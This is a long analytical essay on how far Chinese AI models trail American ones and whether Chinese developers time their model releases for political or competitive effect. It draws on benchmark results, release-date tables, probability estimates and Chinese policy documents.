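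Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, scored 43, three points below Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By this measure, Qwen4-Max did not advance the Chinese frontier. Comparing its score with K3.1 Pro's original 55 would wrongly put the gap at 12 points.

The Progress Index, which began in October and tracks when models reach earlier levels of ability, puts K3.1 Pro 93 days behind an American model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) also reports that Amazon, which has ample money and chips, took 177 days to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with its model Ergo. In July, K3 was ahead of Google's, Meta's and SpaceX's models on Epoch AI's index, according to Mowshowitz. The "American frontier" often means just OpenAI and Anthropic, and other American companies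 trail them too.

### Developers' own results

Developers usually report smaller gaps than independent testers find. DeepSeek reported scores for V4 Pro that were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI scored Opus 4.6 199 points higher than V4 Pro, which means its odds of success were about three times as high. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which implies a lag of two months at most, while CAISI put the lag at six months.

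Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cyber skills or very long documents. Moonshot also ran all 35 at the maximum effort setting, where a model uses many more tokens to reach an answer.

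Contamination is another possible reason. If a benchmark's questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, the model can do well by remembering answers. Developers can also train on problems that merely resemble those in well-known tests. Testers guard against both by keeping some benchmarks secret, which they call held-out tests. These are some of CAISI's results:

| Benchmark | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
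|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | held out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly held out | 46% | 63% | 79% |

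V4 Pro scored close to Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks and far below it on the two held-out ones, as we would expect if contamination had inflated its scores on public tests. But it also scored far below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so contamination may explain less of the gap than the held-out results alone suggest. The last three benchmarks are also harder, so they may show differences in capability that the first three are too easy to detect.

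Kimi K2 Thinking showed a similar pattern in late 2025. CAISI found that it scored half a percentage point below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test on which both scored almost 90 percent. K2 Thinking solved 40 percent of the hacking tasks in Cybench, compared with about 74 percent for GPT-5.

American developers also choose flattering tests, so the fair comparison is whether Chinese models' scores drop more under independent testing. There is some evidence that they do. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, probably because open-weight developers try harder to raise public scores.

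Some self-reported results are accurate. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, and Artificial Analysis measured 67.2 percent. Artificial Analysis tested the model through paid access before Moonshot published the weights, so Maier (2026) went too far in writing, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until then. Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max beat both Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro at coding, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). Qwen4-Max's lower score on the Artificial Analysis index does not disprove this claim, because the index covers more than coding.

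### CAISI's method and its interest in the result

CAISI has a reason to find a large gap between American and Chinese models. It is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

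The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro may have been politically motivated, noting that CAISI's chart showed the gap between US and Chinese models widening while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant. CAISI's own result for GLM-5.2 two months later also fits poorly with a widening gap.

Its method has weaknesses unrelated to politics. The formula gives each model a single ability score, although V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and lost badly to it in hacking. That score therefore depends on how much each field counts. The method weights all five equally, which others might not do. The formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, whereas Epoch AI's method estimates how well each benchmark does so.

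CAISI also limits how many tokens a model can use on longer tasks. This makes costs comparable, but it can lower the scores of models that need many tokens to reach an answer. K3.1 Pro, for example, used 150 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, against a median of 87 million. The wording of a question can also affect scores, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics when CAISI did not use the instructions that Z.ai recommended.

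Nobody outside CAISI can fully check its held-out tests, because publishing them would make them useless. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to show it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency trying to disparage Chinese AI might have left out.

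The best check on CAISI's results comes from Britain's AISI, which has its own tests and in July found about the same lag in GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as CAISI did. The two agencies work together, so their results are not fully independent. Still, CAISI's political position gives more reason to distrust what ministers say about its reports than to reject its scores.

### Distillation

Distillation is one explanation for why Chinese developers stay a few months behind. Training on a stronger model's answers is cheaper than finding good answers through trial and error, because the stronger model's developer has already done that search. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work.

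Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder reports that he also accused it of using Nvidia chips covered by export controls. According to scaling01, Anthropic says it has repeatedly traced distillation to Chinese companies. Scaling01 believes distillation happens but says outsiders don't know how much it helps.

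Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its design, which it says turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. K3 was also the largest open model so far, and larger models are generally more capable. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out just 37 days before K3, so Moonshot could have used its answers only in the last part of K3's training, though it could have used older Claude models for longer.

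Mowshowitz thinks distillation, or training on another model's answers, is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. He cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3 was about eight months behind in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mowshowitz thinks K3 was less far behind in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks. Distillation would produce this pattern, because another model's answers are most useful in post-training.

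K3's weak hacking scores also seemed to fit the accusation. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced cyber attacks, so answers copied from Claude would teach K3 to program but not to hack. The Decoder suggests this is why K3 did so much better on general tests than on ExploitBench. Alternatively, K3 may simply have been worse at the hard reasoning needed to write such attacks.

Moonshot probably developed much of K3.1 Pro's ability to attack networks through its own training rather than by copying. Three months after K3, K3.1 Pro attacked simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts so that people cannot freely obtain such help. K3.1 Pro could still be weak at writing browser exploits, a different skill that Moonshot says it deliberately reduced.

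If distillation does matter, it would produce a steady lag without any plan about timing. Suppose a Chinese developer needs one month to collect a new American model's answers, two months to train on them and one month to test the result. It will match a model released on 1 March by 1 July, and one released on 1 June by 1 October. If A(t) is American ability at time t, Chinese ability is

C(t) = A(t − d),

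where d is the time the copying takes, here four months. An observer might notice that the July release came just before a summit, but the date would have followed from the American release in March.

Developers also learn from published research and from seeing which of their rivals' ideas succeed. This takes time too, so it could produce a steady lag even without copying. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence of distillation and even weaker evidence that anyone chose release dates for political effect. A change in the lag would be more informative. If American companies block distillation and Chinese models then fall further behind, copying was probably important, unless the new chip rule caused the larger lag.

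### Models that companies have not released

Public release dates do not show when a company first had a model. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too short because leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

The gap between what American and Chinese developers possess is

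possession lag = public lag + H(US) − H(China),

where H is the time a country's developers keep a finished model before releasing it. If the public lag is five months, American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, the possession lag is seven months.

The public lag can therefore shrink without any improvement in China. If American companies start waiting two months longer because of safety tests or legal worries, Chinese models will appear to have caught up by two months. scaling01 suspects this is partly why K3 looked so strong in July, since OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished better models that they hadn't released. If so, the gap may have appeared to narrow in 2026 partly because American companies were more cautious about releasing models.

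Chinese developers could also be holding models back. Mowshowitz notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the earlier Chinese trend, so it gives no sign of this. But a company that held every model back for the same number of months would also produce a smooth trend, and outside tests could not detect the delay.

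## Whether release dates are chosen for political or competitive effect

If a company delays a model to suit a particular event, its release dates may reveal the delay. Each possible motive predicts a different pattern. If releases serve a national strategy, they should fall near summits, leaders' speeches and American decisions on tariffs or chips. If developers are competing with one another, their models should appear just before or after rivals' launches. A company that needs money or customers would prefer to release in the weeks around a funding round, a stock market listing or a trade fair. If chip supply determines the timing, a model should come out soon after training ends, and its date should match outside events only as often as chance allows.

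Politics and competition are more likely to explain the day of a release than the season. A company can hold a finished model for a week to suit a conference, or launch it a few days early to spoil a rival's announcement, but it can't bring a release forward by three months if the model is still in training.

### Dates of the main releases

The table below lists the day a developer announced a model separately from the day it published the weights. DeepSeek (2025) gives the date for R1 on the company's own website, and DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives the date for the final V4-Flash. For Kimi K2 Thinking, TestingCatalog (2025) reproduces Moonshot's announcement. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) relies on a company statement. Park gives the dates when the weights for V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max were published. The state news agency Xinhua reported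 in December that Z.ai had launched GLM-5.4 in November, but did not give the day.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4, preview | 24 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | by 17 June 2026 | up to 4 |
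| Kimi K3 | 16 or 17 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 10 or 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, final | 31 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | July 2026 | 12 August 2026 | about 3 weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | by 5 November 2026 | up to 13 |
| Qwen4-Max | 11 November 2026 | no date given | – |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | not mentioned by Xinhua | – |

Sources give different release dates for Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) appeared on 16 July and described the model as hours old. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), a Reuters report, gives 17 July. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington in summer, so both dates could be right. Park lists K3 under 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights.

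Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* had said they would be out "by July 27", and Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) counted down to the same day. Yicai's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3模型权重、技术报告* (2026) reported at 23:22 on 27 July, Beijing time, that the weights and the technical report were available. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, gives the same date.

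Moonshot released the weights of K2 Thinking and K2.6 on the day it announced the models, but waited more than a week to release those of K3 and K3.1 Pro. It said it needed the time before K3's weight release to work out technical details with hosting companies and maintainers of open-source tools. This is plausible, since K3 has almost three times as many parameters as K2. The delay also made Moonshot the only company selling access to K3 for ten days, although it had to stop taking new subscriptions after three.

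The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* warned that nobody outside the company could yet confirm the parameter count or reproduce the test scores, although several independent testers had already evaluated K3 through paid access. A company could therefore get headlines for a political occasion before its weights were ready.

### R1 and the American inauguration

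DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies thought the timing looked calculated. DeepSeek's own list of releases suggests that R1 was simply the next step in a steady run of launches. The company previewed its reasoning work with R1-Lite on 20 November 2024, updated an older model on 10 December, released V3 on 26 December and launched its phone app on 15 January, five days before R1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so a gap of less than a month between them is not surprising.

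The Lunar New Year public holiday, which began on 28 January 2025, also gave DeepSeek a reason to finish in January, because many employees travel home for it. If DeepSeek wanted to release R1 after V3 but before the holiday, it had roughly 20 working days to choose from. A day picked at random from those had about a 1 in 20 chance of being inauguration day.

That low chance is less suspicious than it looks, because observers would have found other dates meaningful too. The outgoing Biden administration had announced new export rules for chips and model weights the week before the inauguration, and Trump announced the Stargate project the day after it. If a release on any of these three days would have seemed deliberate, the chance of a match rises to 15 percent.

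Inauguration day was also a poor choice for a company seeking attention in America, where the news was about Trump. Nvidia's record loss came on 27 January, a week after the release. To plan this effect, DeepSeek would have had to foresee that investors would ignore R1 for several days and then panic, even though V3 had caused no comparable fall a month earlier.

The holiday and the release of V3 explain why R1 came out in January. The inauguration is only a possible reason for the exact day, though DeepSeek could easily have delayed the release by a few days to coincide with it.

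### Kimi K3 and Xi's speech in Shanghai

The case for deliberate timing is stronger for Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model hours before Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. O'Brien (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* that this was "not likely a coincidence". The article's only evidence is the timing, but the judgement is probably right. Organisers set the date of a large conference months ahead, and a company with a nearly finished model could easily aim for it.

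It is less clear whom Moonshot wanted to impress. The conference is both a political event and a trade fair where Chinese AI companies meet customers, investors and journalists. Huawei used it to present a new computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Even a company with no interest in politics would have had reason to launch there, so K3's date fits the commercial explanation as well as the strategic one.

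Moonshot had other reasons to launch in mid-July. The Straits Times cites a Bloomberg report from June that the company was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, ahead of a possible listing in Hong Kong. An impressive model would help with both. MiniMax was preparing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion, for release as early as the third quarter. If MiniMax had launched first, Moonshot could still have claimed the largest open model, but by a much smaller margin. DeepSeek had also promised the final version of V4 for mid-July.

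K3's July launch fit Moonshot's pattern of releasing a model roughly every three months. The company released K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, with 87 days between K2.6 and K3 and 99 days between K3 and K3.1 Pro. Moonshot would therefore have been due for a release in July anyway, though the conference might have moved it by a week or two.

Moonshot published the weights a week after the conference ended on 20 July, so China's most talked-about model was not available to download when Xi called for open source. Releasing the weights by then would have supported his call more strongly. If that was Moonshot's aim, the weights may not have been ready, or a promise to publish them may have been enough.

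The fall in other Chinese AI companies' shares after K3 was announced is a reason to doubt that the industry coordinated the launch. According to Reuters figures relayed by the news aggregator AskFuzz, Z.ai's shares had fallen 21.9 percent by midday after the announcement, and MiniMax's had fallen 13.8 percent. Neither company would have agreed to such losses. Officials might have accepted them for the sake of national prestige, but anyone making that argument would need to show that officials were involved.

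DeepSeek's missed deadline is also hard to reconcile with a plan by officials to present Chinese models together. The company aimed to release the final V4 close to the conference, but V4-Flash came two weeks late and V4-Pro about a month late (DeepSeek, 2026), so neither was out in time for the conference.

DeepSeek's original target also has an ordinary explanation. In April, the company had announced that the names programmers used to call its older models would stop working on 24 July. A final version in mid-July would have given customers a finished model to switch to before then. TechNode also reported that DeepSeek planned to introduce its higher peak-hour prices with the final release, so the delay postponed a price rise.

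The state can benefit from a release without setting its date. On 27 November, People's Daily celebrated the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights, which had happened more than three weeks earlier. No comparable state conference accompanied the model's launch in October. If state media can praise a model whenever it suits them, officials have less reason to care about its exact release date.

### Launches aimed at rivals

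GLM-5.2 is better evidence of competitive timing. Z.ai opened the model to subscribers of its coding plan on Saturday, 13 June 2026, and companies seldom launch models at weekends. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported the news at 14:25. TMTPost's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* put the launch itself at 17:21 and said the API and the weights would follow in the next week. Yicai's *智谱GLM-5.2上线并开源* (2026) reported that both were out by Wednesday morning.

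Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The US government had just restricted Fable 5 so severely that Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, calls the decision an effective ban. Many AI researchers were also angry with Anthropic because Fable 5 contained safeguards that affected their work without notifying them. Lambert thinks Z.ai was keen to take advantage of this mood, and says Chinese open-weight developers have taken every easy marketing win they could for a year or two.

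Lambert inferred the motive from the date, as O'Brien did with K3, but several details of the launch support the inference. Z.ai chose an unusual day, announced the launch only hours ahead and served paying subscribers before the API was ready. A company that had planned the date long in advance would probably have launched everything together on a weekday. The rush could still have had an internal cause, such as a promise to subscribers.

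Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in response to Anthropic's difficulties, because it had only a few days. At most it released a nearly finished model a little sooner. If other developers time their launches in the same way, competition will cause many releases to fall close together without changing how quickly anyone builds models.

Moonshot may have done something similar in April, when it released K2.6 four days before DeepSeek's V4 preview. Rumours about V4 were common enough that DeepSeek used its announcement to remind readers to trust only its official accounts. Moonshot therefore had reason to expect a launch that would take attention away from its own. It also had reasons to release K2.6 that were unrelated to DeepSeek. CnTechPost reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million before the launch and that its valuation had reached $18 billion.

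By July, Moonshot was seeking the $30 billion valuation, and by autumn it was preparing to list its shares. A company that is nearly always raising money will release nearly every model close to a funding round. A Moonshot launch that falls near a funding round is therefore almost no evidence that the company timed it for investors, though investors may well influence its plans.

### The delays of spring 2026

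Companies can also coordinate by delaying releases together. In early April 2026, AI Productivity listed six delayed models: MiniMax-M2.7, three versions of GLM-5, Qwen3.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-pro. Their four developers had paused the releases within about 60 days of one another, and AI Productivity called the wording of their statements "strikingly uniform".

The article quotes none of these statements, so readers can't judge how similar they were. Most companies that postpone a release say it needs more work and will come soon, so four such notices would resemble each other even without coordination. The companies' original announcements, with dates, would be much better evidence than a summary of their tone.

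AI Productivity suggests three explanations: pressure from regulators, a shared business calculation and direct coordination. Moonshot published K2.6 on 20 April and DeepSeek published the V4 preview on 24 April, both with weights on the first day, which shows that regulators had not imposed a lasting ban on the whole industry. Officials might have lifted an order before then or applied it only to some companies. Private guidance is also possible, since Reuters has reported that officials considered limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

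A shortage of chips alone does not explain why some companies waited, because Moonshot and DeepSeek were also short of chips and published their models immediately.

The companies' ownership fits the pattern better. MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi were publicly traded, while Moonshot and DeepSeek were private. If public shareholders dislike giving models away, the four public companies may have behaved alike because they answered to similar investors.

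With only six companies, the match could be a coincidence, and it did not last. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights within four days in June, and Xiaomi soon had an open-weight successor to the model on the list. Alibaba, however, offered the most powerful version of Qwen3.6 only through its API. If all four companies had been following the same instruction, they would probably have returned to open release at about the same time and on similar terms.

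The end of the delays produced another cluster, because K2.6 and V4 appeared in the same week. Trouble with Huawei hardware may have held up V4, whereas Moonshot was keeping to its three-month release schedule. To plan both releases for that week, DeepSeek would have had to know well ahead when V4 would be ready, and its missed deadline in July suggests that it could not predict its own dates very accurately.

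### How many matches luck produces

Examining famous cases one at a time is a poor way to find out whether politics influences release dates, because nobody writes about the releases that didn't coincide with a political event. A fairer test counts all releases and compares the number that did coincide with one to the number expected by chance.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An analyst lists 12 political events in one year and counts a release as a match if it falls on the day of an event or up to three days before or after it. Each event then has a window of seven days. If the windows do not overlap, they cover 84 days, or 23 percent of the year. With 20 releases on random dates, luck produces on average

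20 × 0.23 = 4.6 matches.

Four or five matches are therefore no evidence of political timing. The chance of getting at least k matches by luck is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.23ⁱ × 0.77²⁰⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = 20,

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to pick i releases out of 20. The chance of eight or more matches is about 7 percent, and the chance of nine or more is about 2.5 percent. An analyst who uses the common 5 percent threshold would thus need nine matches before rejecting luck.

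The analyst has to list the events before looking at the release dates, because otherwise it is easy to search the news around each release for something that seems important. If the list grows to 24 events, the windows cover 46 percent of the year and about nine matches would occur by chance on average. The analyst would now need 14 matches for the result to be remarkable. Someone who found nine matches by searching this way, but calculated as if the list had only 12 events, would mistake an average result for a remarkable one.

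The release of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026 shows how easy it is to find a political or competitive event near a release date. Peng reports that, in the same week, DeepSeek hired banks for its stock market listing, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation, and the Tencent-backed chip designer Enflame began trading in Shanghai. Trump and Xi were due to meet about two weeks later. Peng does not claim that any of these events determined the date, but a writer could pick whichever one fit their theory. The summit would count as a match if the window were a month but not if it were a week, so the analyst also has to fix the size of the window in advance.

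DeepSeek's actual release dates also cluster just before Chinese public holidays, a pattern that has nothing to do with politics. The company released or updated 13 models between January 2025 and October 2026. Six of these releases came in the ten days before a public holiday, including R1, the V4 preview and an experimental version of V3.2 released two days before National Day in 2025. Such days made up about a sixth of the period, so about two releases would be expected to fall on them by chance. If the dates were random, the probability of six or more would be about 1 percent.

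A sensible explanation is that teams try to finish before they go on holiday. But the test breaks the rule about listing events in advance, because the pattern and the ten-day window came from looking at the dates. The result also depends on the date of a single release. DeepSeek dates its March 2025 V3 update exactly ten days before a holiday, but the Stanford brief dates it a day earlier, which would cut the count to five and raise the chance of such a result to about 5 percent. Since one day can matter that much in a list of 13 releases, a political pattern based on two or three famous cases deserves little trust.

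The same caution applies to clusters of launches. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes three launches on 31 July 2026: DeepSeek's final V4-Flash, MiniMax's H3 and ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.5. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told the newspaper that this was "no coincidence", but attributed the launches to years of accumulated progress rather than to an agreement between the companies on a date.

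Even three launches on one day are not very surprising when so many companies are active. If ten companies each launched something notable once a month, on random working days, the average would be about 0.48 launches per working day. Three or more launches would fall on about 1.3 percent of working days, or roughly three days in a year of 250 working days. The rates are invented, but ten is a modest figure for an industry with dozens of competitive developers, and the Global Times article included video models as well as language models.

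Park describes a larger cluster of four open-weight models in 30 days and calls the pattern "not accidental". The 30 days run from the release of K3's weights on 27 July to GLM-5.3-Flash on 25 August. Counting from K3's announcement would make the period about 40 days. Park attributes the pace to competition and licensing strategy, but offers no evidence that the companies chose their dates together. The Straits Times likewise reports that Chinese developers were speeding up their releases as the race intensified, and faster releases produce more clusters even when every company acts alone.

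Companies respond to each other's releases, so real release dates are less independent than random ones. If Moonshot launches a model before a summit and two competitors quickly release their own in response, the analyst records three matches, though only one company may have considered the summit. Nine matches would then be weaker evidence than the calculation implies, so the analyst should count each such group as one match.

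Even 20 launches at the World AI Conference would not show whether the strategic or the commercial view is right, because both predict launches there. A better list would separate political events that attract no customers, such as a summit between two presidents, from trade fairs where no Chinese leader speaks, such as the Web Summit in Lisbon. If Chinese developers regularly launched models before summits but not around foreign trade fairs, politics would be the better explanation. Testing for competition would require a third list, of rivals' launches, and some way of knowing which ones the developers could have foreseen.

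No one has published such a test for Chinese releases, and the 11 models in the table are too few to support one. For now, the release dates provide some evidence, mainly from K3 and GLM-5.2, that companies time releases for publicity, but very little evidence that officials choose the dates.

### How long finished models wait

A developer can choose a release date freely only if the model is ready before then. A long gap between the end of training and the release would therefore be the most direct evidence of strategic timing, and would also help show whether companies withhold stronger models. But developers usually don't disclose when they finished a model, and the few clues they give are vague.

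DeepSeek said at V4's launch that the model was "already driving our in-house agentic coding". Moonshot said that late in K3's development, an early version had done most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that control how chips carry out calculations. Both companies therefore used their models before the public could. Neither said for how long, and Moonshot was describing a version it was still improving. Developers everywhere test models on their own work, so this is not a sign of concealment.

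For K3.1 Pro, there is at least a rough limit on how long the finished model could have waited for release. Moonshot AI describes it as K3 with much more post-training, and the two launches were 99 days apart. If the extra training started when K3 came out and took two months, the finished model could have waited no more than about five and a half weeks, and Moonshot also had to test it and prepare its service during that time. The wait could have been longer if the training began before K3's launch, which is possible.

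DeepSeek was willing to publish V4 early. It released the preview's weights in April and then spent another 111 days on the final V4-Pro. A company that wanted to hide its progress would be unlikely to release an unfinished version and tell competitors that a better one was coming. This is little evidence, however, about any other models DeepSeek may have had.

A model's answers can also help show when its training ended. If it can accurately describe an event from May without searching the internet, its developer cannot have finished training it before May. Training may have ended months later, because developers often collect their data well before they finish. This method could therefore disprove a claim that a company had held back a finished model for a year, but it would not detect a delay of a few weeks.

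Timing a release to a political event would require only a short delay. If 12 suitable events were spread evenly over the year, a developer that finished a model on a random day would wait an average of 15 days for the next one. Moonshot took almost that long to publish K3's weights after announcing the model, for an ordinary technical reason. So if a company waited only two weeks, an accurate completion date would not be enough to show whether the delay was political. Researchers would also need internal messages or witnesses to learn why the company waited.

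Testing and preparation would be unlikely to explain a wait of several months between finishing a model and releasing it. The known dates include no such wait, but they do not rule one out. Records of when a company rented its chips, or accounts from former employees, could show that a model had been ready long before its launch.

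## How much the Chinese government decides about releases

Officials may decide whether a company can publish a model at all, even if they do not choose the release date. If the government decides this, we would expect companies to change their plans when officials tell them to, even if they lose money by doing so. If companies decide and officials tolerate the results, we would expect companies under the same policy to make different choices, and official plans to mostly endorse what companies already do.

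The government could also hold a veto that it seldom uses. Until a model alarmed officials enough that they blocked it, the record of releases would look the same as if companies decided everything.

### Plans and rules before 2026

When Xi Jinping called for open source in Shanghai, he repeated a nine-year-old slogan. 开源开放, or "open source and openness", first appeared in the government's AI development plan of July 2017. Webster points out that Google researchers had published the design behind today's language models only a few days earlier, so the drafters cannot have been thinking of those models' weights. They wanted industries to share code and technical advances. State media later used the slogan for cloud computing and data sets, and in March 2026 the news agency Xinhua applied it to the design of AI chips, according to The Strategist.

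China's 2021 five-year plan encouraged institutions to publish their code, because officials thought this would speed up technical progress. But Baidu and Z.ai kept their best models closed for years, apparently without trouble from officials.

China's main rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". They apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. A developer that only uploads weights to Hugging Face does not offer such a service, so the rules do not directly govern the upload. They can still affect the weights, because a company that also runs the model as a chatbot in China has to make it follow political rules, and Webster notes that published weights already include some of this political training.

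In May 2025 People's Daily printed an article by Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, on how to apply Xi's political doctrine to AI. Tang called open and closed source the industry's "two legs". So an AI founder could still defend closed models in the party's newspaper four months after DeepSeek's R1 had made open ones famous.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan that August. Cheung and Wang report that the plan set goals for open models and promised to help developing countries strengthen their AI. Alibaba was already publishing weights before R1, and Baidu, Moonshot and Z.ai had released major open models that summer. The government was therefore setting targets for something companies had already begun, which fits the view that companies decide what to release and officials approve. The targets may still have influenced developers that started later.

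### Xi's speech of July 2026

In his speech of 17 July, Xi set out four views on international AI development. The first was about openness and included the call to encourage open source. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control.

People who think Beijing wants companies to publish their best models can quote the first view, and people who expect a ban can quote the second. Xi did not set a level of ability in either passage above which a developer should keep its weights private. Chinese leaders usually mention development and security together, as Xi did here and in 2014, when he called development "the foundation of security" and security "a precondition of development". Praise for openness therefore does not mean that officials have stopped worrying about control.

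Both halves of the speech are also vague. Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says "control" can mean things other than preventing an AI system from going rogue. On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, issued an action plan with other departments. The plan lists a shared open-source ecosystem alongside good data, affordable computing power and joint training of AI specialists, according to 新京报's *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途* (2026). The government could keep such promises by sharing data sets, tools and small models, even if the best models stayed in China.

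State media were less careful. On 21 July, six days before Moonshot published the weights, People's Daily's website carried an article from Science and Technology Daily, *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), that celebrated Kimi K3 as the largest open-source model in the world. Any official who wanted to stop the release would have had to block a model that a state newspaper had just praised for being open.

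### Signs of tighter control

Other parts of the government were meanwhile trying to keep AI technology in China. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. During the review, the authorities barred Manus's chief executive and chief researcher from leaving the country, according to Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*. To keep open weights in China, officials would have to act before the release, because a release, unlike a takeover, can't be undone.

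In May, government agencies began requiring some leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) attributes this to people who asked for anonymity.

The most direct evidence about models is a Reuters report from 7 July, which also relied on unnamed people. They described meetings over the previous month in which the Commerce Ministry and technology companies discussed limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carries the full report, which makes clear how many people supported each claim:

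| Claim about the meetings | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Officials discussed limits on foreign access, including to unreleased models | three |
| Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended | three |
| The limits could cover both closed models and more open ones | two |
| The scope was undecided, and only future models might be affected | two |
| Leaking or stealing AI technology could become a national security offence | one |
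| New rules could restrict who may fund AI startups | one |

Three sources are fairly good evidence that the meetings took place. Two sources support the claim that matters most here, that the limits could cover open models. The ministry, the NDRC and the three companies did not respond to Reuters, which could not establish whether or when the limits would take effect.

The Financial Times reported in July that officials might add model weights to China's export catalogue, the list of technologies that companies cannot freely export. Reuters could not immediately verify this. The OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* also mentions chip technology and key training data, but software wrote the entry from news articles, so it adds little independent support.

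These measures can be compatible with open release. An engineer who moves abroad can teach a foreign company how to build the next model, while published weights mainly give the company a finished one. A government that wanted both influence and an advantage could keep engineers at home and still let developers publish weights. DeepSeek published the final versions of V4 about two months after Bloomberg reported the travel limits, which fits such a policy.

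### The three-tier proposal

In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing the technology into three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would normally keep core technology that affects national security unpublished, or share it only within a strictly controlled group.

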